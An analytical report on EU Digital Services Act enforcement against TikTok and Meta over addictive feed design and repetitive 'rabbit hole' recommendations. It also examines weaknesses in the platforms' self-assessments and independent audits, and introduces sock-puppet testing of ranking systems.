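TikTok has given compulsive use more attention in its reports over time. According to Isola, the company named ten systemic risks in 2023, none of which was about excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the Commission opened an investigation, it added a category for online well-being. The safeguards it listed included a default screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day for minors. In 2025 it renamed the category "online engagement" but left the safeguards much the same.

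The 2025 report uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated similar videos. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) writes that TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see. It also accepts that watching similar videos repeatedly may affect their well-being, even if every video complies with its rules.

TikTok then rates the severity of online engagement risks as "Medium-High" and their probability as "Likely", which gives an inherent risk of "Medium-High" before safeguards. It lowers the rating to "Medium" after taking its safeguards into account.

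These ratings cover the whole category, which includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges as well as Concentrated Content. The combined rating might fall if warnings about dangerous challenges worked well, even if the measures against repetition failed completely. The report gives little information about how often the feed recommends similar videos after a first viewing, or whether those videos become more extreme, so a reader cannot reconstruct how TikTok arrived at "Medium".

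The main safeguard against repetition is dispersion, which means spacing out similar posts or replacing some of them. TikTok uses models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that its rules allow but that may become a problem in quantity, such as borderline extreme dieting and fitness, or personal accounts of mental health problems. The software must first recognise each video's theme. X's feed also spaces out similar posts.

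How much this helps depends on how much repetition the system allows. Suppose a user would otherwise see 120 dieting videos among the 200 they watch in an evening. A rule against showing two in a row would still allow 100, while a limit of one in five would allow 40. TikTok doesn't disclose its limit, saying only that it adjusts its "risk tolerance" in line with the latest information.

TikTok supports the lower rating with figures for removed videos. From July 2024 to March 2025, after user reports, it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Isola rightly objects that removals do not measure repetition. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits. If moderators removed two of the dieting videos in the example for breaking the rules, the removal count would rise, but the user would see almost the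 same videos that evening.

TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. That is about 1.5% of its roughly 170 million EU users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) notes that such a number can't show whether the tool works. The filters might protect those users well, or the same themes might reach them under other hashtags.

A better test would compare users with and without dispersion, and TikTok may have run one. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the review, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of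 videos about sadness and suicide.

Withholding a safety feature from people who may need it is hard to defend. But a company that did so for a control group could count how many videos on each theme people saw with and without the feature, and how many people in each group saw very high numbers. Those counts would be much better evidence for a residual risk rating than removals.

Even so, TikTok's report treats the subject more directly than Meta's do. The 2025 reports for Facebook and Instagram do not list physical and mental well-being as a separate risk area. Meta says that health effects can arise in all its problem areas and that it considers them when scoring severity. Isola found no dedicated analysis of engagement-driven design in either report.

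### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission usually starts by asking a company for information, either informally or by a binding decision. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. Officials can also interview people who consent, inspect offices and require staff to explain the algorithms. They may do all this before opening formal proceedings. Once the Commission opens proceedings, national regulators can no longer act on the same suspected breach.

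If the Commission still suspects a breach after investigating, it sends the company its preliminary findings and explains what changes it thinks are necessary. The company can see the case file, apart from confidential material, and has at least 14 days to reply. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, also gives its opinion.

The Commission can then close the case or adopt a non-compliance decision. Such a decision orders the company to comply and can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover if the breach was intentional or negligent. For a breach of the systemic-risk rules, the company must also submit an action plan and pay for an independent audit of whether it carries out the plan. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

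Further delay can bring daily penalties, but the limit in Article 76 is awkwardly worded. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) interprets it as 5% of annual turnover per day, while the Commission interprets it as 5% of average *daily* turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the daily penalty could reach €5 billion on Peers's reading and about €14 million on the Commission's. The Commission's reading is far more plausible, since two days of penalties at the higher rate would exceed the maximum fine of €6 billion.

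The Commission also has two faster options. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures based on initial evidence that the company broke the law and that users face serious damage. It can also accept commitments from the company, which become legally binding and end the case without a fine. If the company breaks them, the Commission can fine it or reopen the case.

### TikTok Lite

The quickest result so far concerned TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Its reward scheme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

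The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing whether it might be addictive, especially for children. It opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the scheme through interim measures. TikTok suspended it two days later. TikTok committed to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case.

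TikTok paid no fine, and the Commission made no final finding that it had broken the law. The case shows that the duty to assess a feature before launch can have quick results. But TikTok could drop a new reward scheme without changing its main app, to which infinite scroll and personalised ranking are central. In February 2026 the Commission also opened proceedings against the online retailer Shein, partly over points awarded for user activity.

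### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The European Commission opened a broader investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), which concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users. By constantly rewarding people with new videos, the features may put their brains into "autopilot mode" and reduce their self-control. The Commission also says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night.

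The Commission also alleges that TikTok's safeguards don't work. It says that users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system.

A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the EU's findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them by every available means (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*).

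Documents from US lawsuits support parts of the Commission's case. According to KGI, TikTok measured night-time use in internal studies, which found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. Another internal document says that minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time voluntarily, yet TikTok's screen-time tools rely on them to do so.

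The documents also suggest that TikTok limited how well the tools could work. A senior executive wrote that the company could accept a 5% fall in time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users. TikTok staff called this limit on lost engagement a "guardrail metric". Among users aged 13 to 17, the heaviest tenth spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app. A 5% cut from 242 minutes would leave about 230.

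That limit is hard to reconcile with a duty to take "effective" measures. However, the evidence comes mostly from plaintiffs' filings, some of it is several years old, and much of it concerns American users. KGI acknowledges that the companies have not yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence.

The July 2026 preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram covers the same features. The European Commission alleges that Meta failed to assess the features' risks adequately and disregarded information about minors' use at night. It also alleges that Meta ignored the possibility that the way it optimises formats such as reels and stories encourages compulsive use.

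The Commission found Meta's time management tools too easy to dismiss, including those turned on by default for teenagers. It also criticised the tips and mental health links that Meta keeps on a separate "safety centre" page. Among other changes, it wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Meta can examine the file and reply in writing.

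In the US documents that KGI reviewed, Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature reminding them to take a break. A tool that almost nobody turns on can do little to reduce a risk across a whole platform. Turning it on by default helps only if people don't dismiss it immediately, which the Commission says is easy to do.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

The November 2026 finding concerns TikTok's ranking itself. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos on a topic such as weight loss, the feed treats this as interest and recommends more. The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to adequately assess this rabbit hole effect or take effective measures against it. According to Martin, officials told reporters it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

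The Commission says that dispersion does not sufficiently reduce how often TikTok recommends similar videos, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Its explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), is that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over users' choice to see less of something.

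TikTok's formula is secret, but X's shows how this could happen. X's "Not interested" penalty depends on how likely the user is to press the button. If someone presses it once on a dieting video and then watches the next three to the end, the system may predict that they will watch another and are unlikely to press the button again. The penalty would then barely lower the score.

Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos. One official said the investigators did not need the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the central claim that dispersion fails. The press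 release doesn't include how often test users saw similar videos.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend content, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresent how the platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It says it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

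Removing viewing time as a signal would address the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where a long session can mean either enjoyment or a failure to stop. Some impulsive signals would remain, because people can like a video almost as thoughtlessly as they watch it, and the Commission's description of rabbit holes includes likes. TikTok would also lose information about the many people who watch without pressing anything. A regulator would need to compare the new feed with the old one to know whether repetition had fallen.

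The case may affect other companies. Officials said they were looking beyond TikTok, and the Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram in a separate case. Officials also said the TikTok investigation inspired a provision in the proposed KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

### Is the law clear enough?

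The main legal objection is that companies could not have known from Articles 34 and 35 that autoplay had to be off by default. Julian Morgan makes this argument in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). EU law allows authorities to punish a company only under a rule clear enough for it to know in advance what it had to do. Article 35(3) lets the Commission publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation, and Morgan notes that it has published none on addictive design. He expects this to be decisive in court, though he considers the harm real and action overdue.

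The Commission does have guidelines under another provision, Article 28, which protects minors on all online platforms. Under these guidelines, as Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt describe them in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), platforms should turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default and should not expose minors to endless scrolling. The Commission also encourages platforms to protect adults in the same way. The guidelines help the Commission, but they are much less specific about adults, and it published them only in July 2025, more than a year after opening both investigations.

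Morgan's objection is stronger against some of the Commission's claims than others. Article 34 expressly requires companies to consider the design of their recommender systems and the effects on mental well-being, so Meta and TikTok can hardly say they did not know they had to assess them. It is less clear that the law requires a particular autoplay setting. A court could therefore uphold a finding that an assessment was inadequate and still reject some of the changes the Commission wants.

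Companies can also invoke their freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. X did so when the Commission objected to its blue verification badges. Isola reports that the Commission rejected the argument because the law may limit this freedom where necessary and proportionate, and because changing the badges left the essence of X's business intact. TikTok could make a stronger case, since viewing time probably contributes more to its income than the badges did to X's.

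### Disputed harm and lawful speech

Researchers disagree about how much harm social media causes. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, so a link between heavy use and depression does not show which causes the other. In a December 2023 report, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but found that it can harm some adolescents.

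Articles 34 and 35 do not require proof that harm has already occurred. The risks to be assessed include "foreseeable" negative effects, and TikTok accepts in its own report that repeated exposure may affect well-being. That is enough when the Commission only wants a proper assessment. When it wants a company to give up its main ranking signal, it should also have to show roughly how large the effect is, because otherwise no one can judge whether the remedy is proportionate.

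Safeguards may also restrict freedom of expression. If a platform spaces out videos about mental health, it may hide videos by people who describe their recovery along with videos that romanticise despair. Someone who has just received a diagnosis may want to see many videos on the subject. Article 35 requires companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, and officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing content.

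How TikTok makes the change matters because dispersion requires somebody to decide which lawful subjects people should see less often. A system that follows explicit preferences leaves more of that decision to the user. Someone who wants recovery videos can ask for them, and someone who has pressed "not interested" ten times can stop seeing diet videos. The Commission's preference for explicit signals is therefore easier to defend than a demand for stricter dispersion.

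### Companies grading themselves

Under Article 34, the company that profits from a feature also assesses its risks. The company chooses the categories, the rating scale and the evidence, and can lower a feature's risk rating without showing that its safeguards work. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which studied risks to elections and public debate, found no substantive progress between the first two rounds of published reports.

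The official summary of those reports has a similar weakness. Each year, the Board and the Commission must report on the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. Their first report mentions the addictive nature of social media, according to the Polish regulator UKE in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*. But Agence Europe reports in *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms* that the report used data supplied by the platforms and considered their management of risks generally effective. A few months later, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's measures against addictive design were not effective.

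*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board should examine companies' assessments critically and use research by academics and civil society groups.

The case for self-assessment is that only the company knows its systems well and can test a change on millions of users. Self-assessment also puts the company's claims on record, so in the rabbit hole case the Commission could point out that TikTok had identified some of the problems itself but had failed to analyse them properly. Self-assessment would be more useful if the Commission required common measures, such as how many minors use the app after midnight or how many similar videos the most exposed 1% of users see.

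### Delay and political pressure

The only one of these cases to produce a lasting change in a product is TikTok Lite. The others have moved slowly, as a comparison with the Commission's case against X shows. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. If the newer cases took as long, the timetable would be:

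| Case | Opened | Preliminary finding | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: badges, advertising archive and data access | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| TikTok: addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | July 2027, if as slow as X |
| Facebook and Instagram: addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | December 2027, if as slow as X |
| TikTok: rabbit holes | February 2024 | November 2026 | April 2028, if as slow as X |

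These cases might take longer, since the effect of a feed on mental health is harder to judge than a misleading badge. The DSA sets no deadline for ending formal proceedings, and appeals could add years. A 13-year-old who joined TikTok when the Commission opened its investigation will be 17 by April 2028.

Officials say they spent two and a half years building their capacity to investigate, and some of that work should speed up later cases. Morgan, writing for Verfassungsblog, thinks preliminary findings also give the Commission leverage to negotiate design changes before any court has tested its powers. TikTok had already settled the advertising transparency part of the investigation through binding commitments in December 2025. A similar deal on infinite scroll might help users sooner than a fine, but it would leave the meaning of Articles 34 and 35 unresolved and could let a company make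 only modest changes.

The US government has also put pressure on the Commission. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. After the Commission fined X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the US, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the DSA. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

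The charge of anti-American bias is weak. A platform's size determines whether the strictest duties apply, and Peers notes that nearly half of the companies subject to them are not American. Two of the three preliminary findings on addictive design and rabbit holes concern TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company. It is harder to tell whether the pressure has delayed or softened any decision, because the Commission deliberates in private. It did issue its finding against Meta seven months after the visa bans, but Meta will not have to pay or change anything unless the Commission adopts a final decision or Meta offers commitments.

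## Annual independent audits under the Digital Services Act

A company that rates its own risks, as TikTok did when it lowered its "online engagement" risk to "Medium", has a reason to be lenient. Article 37 of the DSA therefore requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, which include assessing its risks, explaining its recommender systems and answering people who report illegal content.

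Companies have published two full rounds of audit reports since 2024 and part of a third. The auditors found many breaches, but few concerned how feeds affect users. In the first round, auditors gave no verdict on whether Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their systemic-risk duties.

### Who audits, and on what terms

The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Article 37, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, limits the auditor's resulting dependence on the company. The audit firm can't sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

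The company must give the auditor all relevant data, open its premises and answer questions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company to hand over descriptions of its internal controls, an explanation of its algorithms and the benchmarks it uses to judge its compliance before the audit starts. It also lets the auditor demand personal data, interviews with staff and access to test environments. The company may not influence the auditor's methods, and the auditor must attach its contract with the company to the report.

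For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about its benchmarks.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

Each conclusion requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. An auditor who can't reach that level must explain why, in what auditors call a disclaimer of opinion.

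The report also includes an overall opinion, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. A platform that fails one duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails thirty.

Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that explains how it will carry them out. The company may reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. A negative opinion does not itself lead to a penalty. The Commission can use it as evidence, but must establish a breach itself before imposing a fine.

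### Five ways to gather evidence

The first auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. It lists five techniques. An auditor who wanted to know whether a platform's option for a feed without profiling really worked could use them as follows:

- **Inspection:** read documents, settings or samples of code, for instance to see whether the software ignores a user's history once the option is on.
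- **Observation:** watch staff carry out a procedure, such as releasing a new version of the feed.
- **Inquiry:** interview the people responsible.
- **Confirmation:** get evidence directly from a third party, such as a contractor that stores the platform's logs.
- **Re-performance:** carry out the procedure independently, by turning on the option and checking whether the feed changes.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) points out that these techniques come from financial auditing. An invoice approval procedure that works today will probably work tomorrow unless someone changes it. A recommender system, however, keeps learning from new data, and the company keeps testing new versions of it.

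An auditor's choice of test dates matters a great deal, even when the testing technique stays the same. Suppose the option for a feed without profiling fails for 30 days in a row during a 300-day audit period. An auditor who tests it on one randomly chosen day has a 10% chance of detecting the failure. Testing on ten random days raises the chance to about 65%, while ten tests spaced 30 days apart would be certain to detect it.

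### The same duties, tested differently

Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round audit reports, totalling about 180 pages. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Two researchers independently read each report, and the team recorded what the auditors said about their methods, evidence, limitations and conclusions on three sets of legal provisions. This made twelve comparisons, one for each platform and set of provisions. The table combines Facebook and Instagram because EY's reports on them were nearly identical.

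| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works, including a feed without profiling (Articles 27(3) and 38) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show no profiling-based ads to users known to be minors (Article 28(2)) | Said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors (Article 28(1)) |
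| Target no ads using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions (Article 26(3)) | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on a contract that makes another party responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

For the first duty, a button that was easy to find but did nothing would pass EY's test of Facebook but fail its test of YouTube. A button that worked only on the day of the test could pass the YouTube test. For the third duty, none of the tests would detect a system that inferred an illness from someone's viewing and used permitted categories to show them related ads.

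KPMG wrote that it could not determine whether TikTok's options had altered recommendations appropriately "throughout the entire Evaluation Period" because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. A positive conclusion was harder for KPMG to justify because it asked a harder question than EY, which could conclude that a menu was accessible without a year's evidence.

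KPMG's negative conclusion is still odd, because the Commission's rules allow one only when the auditor has reasonable assurance that the company did not comply. If missing evidence was the only ground, a disclaimer would have fitted the rules better. But TikTok may have been responsible for the missing evidence, and a company that can't reconstruct how its feed changed during the year has little basis for claiming that it controlled the feed.

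The pattern comes from a single KPMG report, so it can't show that candid auditors are generally harsher. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Their comparison on minors is uneven because TikTok's disclaimer concerned a different paragraph of Article 28 from the one they set out to compare. They say their sample covers all the published first-round reports on major social platforms, but Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counts eight. One of the four they left out was the report on X, which was by far the most critical on systemic risk.

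### Verdicts on systemic risk

The audit conclusions most relevant to manipulation by feeds concern Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed all 19 first-round reports. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, writes that only X received negative conclusions on these articles. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on the main duties. The rest received positive conclusions, some with comments.

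The positive conclusions mostly meant that the company had followed a process. Auditors checked whether it had documented its risk assessment, linked each risk to a safeguard and kept its policies consistent. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds behind the risk ratings. According to Holznagel, it is unclear whether EY questioned those criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

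Auditors were just as cautious about the separate assessments that companies must carry out before launching risky new features. At least three reports recommended clearer rules for when to do one, but none of the three identified a particular feature that should have been assessed. Doing so would have required the auditor to decide what counts as a "critical" impact.

The Commission's audit rules require the auditor to analyse whether safeguards meet the standard in Article 35, in part by comparing the risk before and after the company introduced them. For TikTok's dispersion of similar videos, the auditor would need to find out how much repetition users saw with and without it. The auditor would be entitled to ask for any results from the control group that TikTok reportedly kept.

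Yet EY expressly gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" in its report on YouTube. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain their programmers' biases, but these seem like good reasons to examine the algorithms.

Auditors must analyse platforms' algorithms, but they must test them only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider a test necessary. Holznagel argues that research, press reports and whistleblowers' disclosures had already given them ample reason for doubt. External warnings count as grounds for doubt under the regulation, but its examples are official reports and guidelines, so an auditor could claim that press coverage wasn't enough.

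### No opinion during an investigation

All four disclaimers concerned services that the Commission was investigating over the same duties. In its Facebook audit, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main parts of Articles 34 and 35. EY explained that it could not gather enough evidence for an opinion because the investigation might produce significant contrary evidence. KPMG gave no conclusion on six provisions in its TikTok audit.

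Albert traces this practice to a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. He thinks auditors also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

The auditors' argument has some merit, because the DSA allows them to give no opinion if they explain why. The Commission may also have evidence from its own tests that neither the company nor the auditor has seen. But reasonable assurance doesn't require an auditor to know everything, and an auditor can ask the company for much of the evidence that the Commission collects from it. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Confidentiality is no obstacle either, since the company can remove sensitive passages from the public version.

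Independent conclusions are also missing where a second opinion would be most useful. In July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of infinite scroll and autoplay. EY's first reports on Facebook and Instagram contained no independent conclusion on Meta's duty to assess such risks, so they could not be compared with the Commission's finding. Albert warns that if auditors stay silent throughout an investigation and any appeals, the gap could last for years.

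### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave its opinion despite the open investigation. It concluded that X had broken parts of Articles 34 and 35, partly because the company had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it.

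FTI also criticised how X assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider also that keeping more of these posts online can increase risk.

X declined to follow these recommendations, saying that the law was still uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. It hired BDO for the next audit, which covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

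Changing auditors is legal, and X may have had reasons other than FTI's verdict. Of the 19 companies and services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress switched. But X went from two negative conclusions to none after the change, and other audit firms could see that a critical report might lose them a client.

One of the Commission's rules could make switching auditors less useful. Each audit must also check whether the company complied in the previous year with Article 37, which requires it to take "due account" of the auditor's recommendations. A new auditor could therefore give a negative conclusion, without repeating the previous auditor's work, if the company had dismissed that auditor's recommendations without good reason.

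### What changed in the second and third rounds

The second round looks better on paper. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in 2026 by the magazine of KPMG, which is itself a DSA auditor, gives the following figures:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 19 | 21 |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
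| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round of audits. In the second, Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. Temu and XNXX had not published their second-round opinions by early December 2025.

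Compact reports a measurable improvement in compliance. That may be right, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. They add up to 100% in each round, so they appear to leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion. Suppose auditors rate 100 duties in the first year, 11 of them negatively, and the next year withhold an opinion on five of those 11. Six of the remaining 95 ratings would be negative, so the negative share would fall from 11% to about 6% without any company changing its behaviour.

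The most common failures involved duties that have little to do with feeds. KPMG found that 43% of second-round reports gave a negative conclusion on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people promptly about their decisions on reported content and how to challenge them. Auditors also repeatedly found problems with terms and conditions and transparency reports. They can check compliance with these duties against records, but they have no record that directly shows whether a feed exploits someone's impulses.

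According to Compact, the third round of audits also covers the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, for companies that have signed it, and new rules on researchers' access to data. It is also the first full audit period since the Commission published its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. The guidelines aren't binding, but companies can adopt them as benchmarks, and auditors can ask why a company departs from them. Scott and Jahangir reported on 1 December 2026, when some of the year's documents had yet to appear, that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines.

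Scott and Jahangir also describe a substantive disagreement between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The case shows that an auditor can criticise a client without losing it.

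### Whose benchmark?

Auditors need to know what counts as compliance, but the DSA often doesn't specify it. Under the Commission's rules, auditors base their criteria on information from the company, including its own benchmarks. Meta defined "timely" handling of user complaints as 72 hours. It interpreted "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor to mean that the user had given an age under 18, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 isn't treated as a minor.

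Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and its assurance report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate. He cites Facebook's feed that is not based on profiling as an example of what this approach can miss. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook did not remember users' choice of that feed, but EY did not mention the problem.

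Holznagel blames the auditors more than the regulation. He argues that the company may supply measurements, but the auditor must decide what the law means, because Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the DSA, not with the company's reading of it. The regulation's preamble doesn't entirely support him, because it says the conclusion should be "positive with comments" if a company meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them. A cautious auditor could take that as permission to pass a company with a weak benchmark.

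Information from the platform can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. TikTok labelled 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked the feed against TikTok's explanations would be relying on the system under audit.

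### The case for professional judgement

Auditors have a reasonable case against stricter instructions. An online shop and a video app pose different risks, and a single list of tests would suit neither very well. Companies could also prepare for tests they knew in advance. The Commission's rules allow for this by repeatedly relying on the auditor's "professional judgment and scepticism". In its comments on the draft rules, CCIA Europe (2023), a technology trade association, asked for enough flexibility to let audit methods evolve after the first year. Even Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could make audits rigid.

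Different auditors may then reach different conclusions about the same duty, as lower courts do with a new law. Holznagel considers this an advantage because several interpretations can help regulators and courts work out what the DSA requires.

This defends auditors who use their judgement and explain it. FTI did so when it used published readability tests to decide whether X's terms were clear, which let readers see the standard and disagree with it. It is much harder to defend a contract in which the auditor promises not to interpret the law.

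### Possible repairs

Better sampling would need no new law, because the regulation already requires samples to represent the whole audit period and to take account of personalisation and of groups such as minors. Solarova and colleagues note that sampling varied widely between audit firms, some of which relied heavily on data reported by the platforms. Small samples are especially likely to miss harms that affect few people. If 1% of users see very large numbers of dieting videos, a random sample of 50 accounts has a 61% chance of including none of these users. An auditor would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one, or could deliberately sample heavy users.

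Common measures, such as night-time use by minors, would make both audits and companies' own risk assessments easier to compare. The Commission could require every auditor to report these measures and let auditors decide what else to test. Solarova and colleagues would also add long-running tests with simulated users, which don't depend on the company's documents.

*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler et al., 2026) proposes a decision-tree toolkit for assessing risks to fundamental rights. For autoplay, an assessor might start with a 15-year-old who is still watching at 1 a.m., since the toolkit treats vulnerability as a matter of situation as well as group membership. The assessor then identifies the right at stake, asks whether the interference with it is justified and proportionate, and records how severe, lasting and reversible the effects are. The toolkit also requires an explicit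 threshold for each category of risk, so another auditor could see exactly where they disagree with the assessment.

Sekwenz and colleagues developed the toolkit through three workshops, with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two invented users. The workshops were a sensible way to design a form, but they don't show that audits using the toolkit would be more accurate. The assessor would still need data on how long teenagers watch at night and what happens when autoplay is off. The toolkit also covers only fundamental rights, not the DSA's separate risk category for health and well-being.

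None of these changes would stop a company from replacing a critical auditor. Compulsory rotation after, say, four years instead of ten would limit cosy relationships, but X's switch shows that changing auditors can also weaken scrutiny. Rotation would work better if someone other than the company chose the next firm. The Commission already charges very large platforms a yearly supervisory fee, so it could collect a similar fee for audits and assign the auditors itself. This would probably require an amendment to the DSA. The Commission could also be accused of picking auditors who shared its views, particularly in cases it was already investigating.

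The easiest fix is for the Commission to say publicly whether an open investigation is a valid reason to withhold an opinion. As of December 2025, according to Albert, it had not formally addressed the question. If the Commission told auditors to report their findings and state what evidence they lacked, BDO could still disagree with FTI about X's feed but would have to explain why.

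## Testing a ranking system from outside

The auditors that platforms hire under the DSA rely heavily on company documents. Researchers can instead test the feed itself, without the company's cooperation. In a behavioural audit, they expose a recommender system to real or simulated user behaviour, such as watching every dieting video to the end, and measure what it shows. They can use automated accounts, record what real people see, or re-order people's feeds in an experiment.

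### Automated accounts

Researchers use the term "sock puppet" for an account that software operates for a test. Because they control everything the account does, they can set up two groups of accounts that differ in only one way. If the two groups' feeds then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the accounts is the likely cause.

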